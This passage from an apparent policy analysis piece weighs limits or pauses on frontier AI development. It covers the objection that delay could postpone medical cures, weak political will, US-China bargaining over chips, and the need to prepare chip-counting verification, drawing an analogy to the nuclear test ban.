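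Limits on AI could also delay cures. Amodei believes AI could help cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his own father died of a disease for which a cure came a few years later. If he is right, many people would die because of each year of delay. This is a much stronger objection to a 20-year halt than to a 90-day wait. Its strength also depends on which systems the limit covers, because hospitals and laboratories could keep using existing models, and researchers could still build specialised ones for medicine.

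Lack of political will is the hardest problem, and better inspectors cannot solve it. In a Future of Life Institute poll that Roussel and colleagues cite, 64 per cent of Americans did not want anyone to develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. But people who hold that view may still vote on jobs or prices. Trump has called fear of AI a "hoax". Beijing would want something in return for accepting limits, most obviously chips, which Amodei and the White House both want to withhold.

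Frightening events have changed governments' minds before. The Soviet Union and the United States signed the nuclear test ban ten months after the Cuban missile crisis. They could act that quickly partly because they had spent years discussing what their instruments could detect. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" want similar preparation for AI. If an incident much worse than the one at Hugging Face persuaded Trump and Xi to accept a limit next year, their officials would still need to know how to count the chips.
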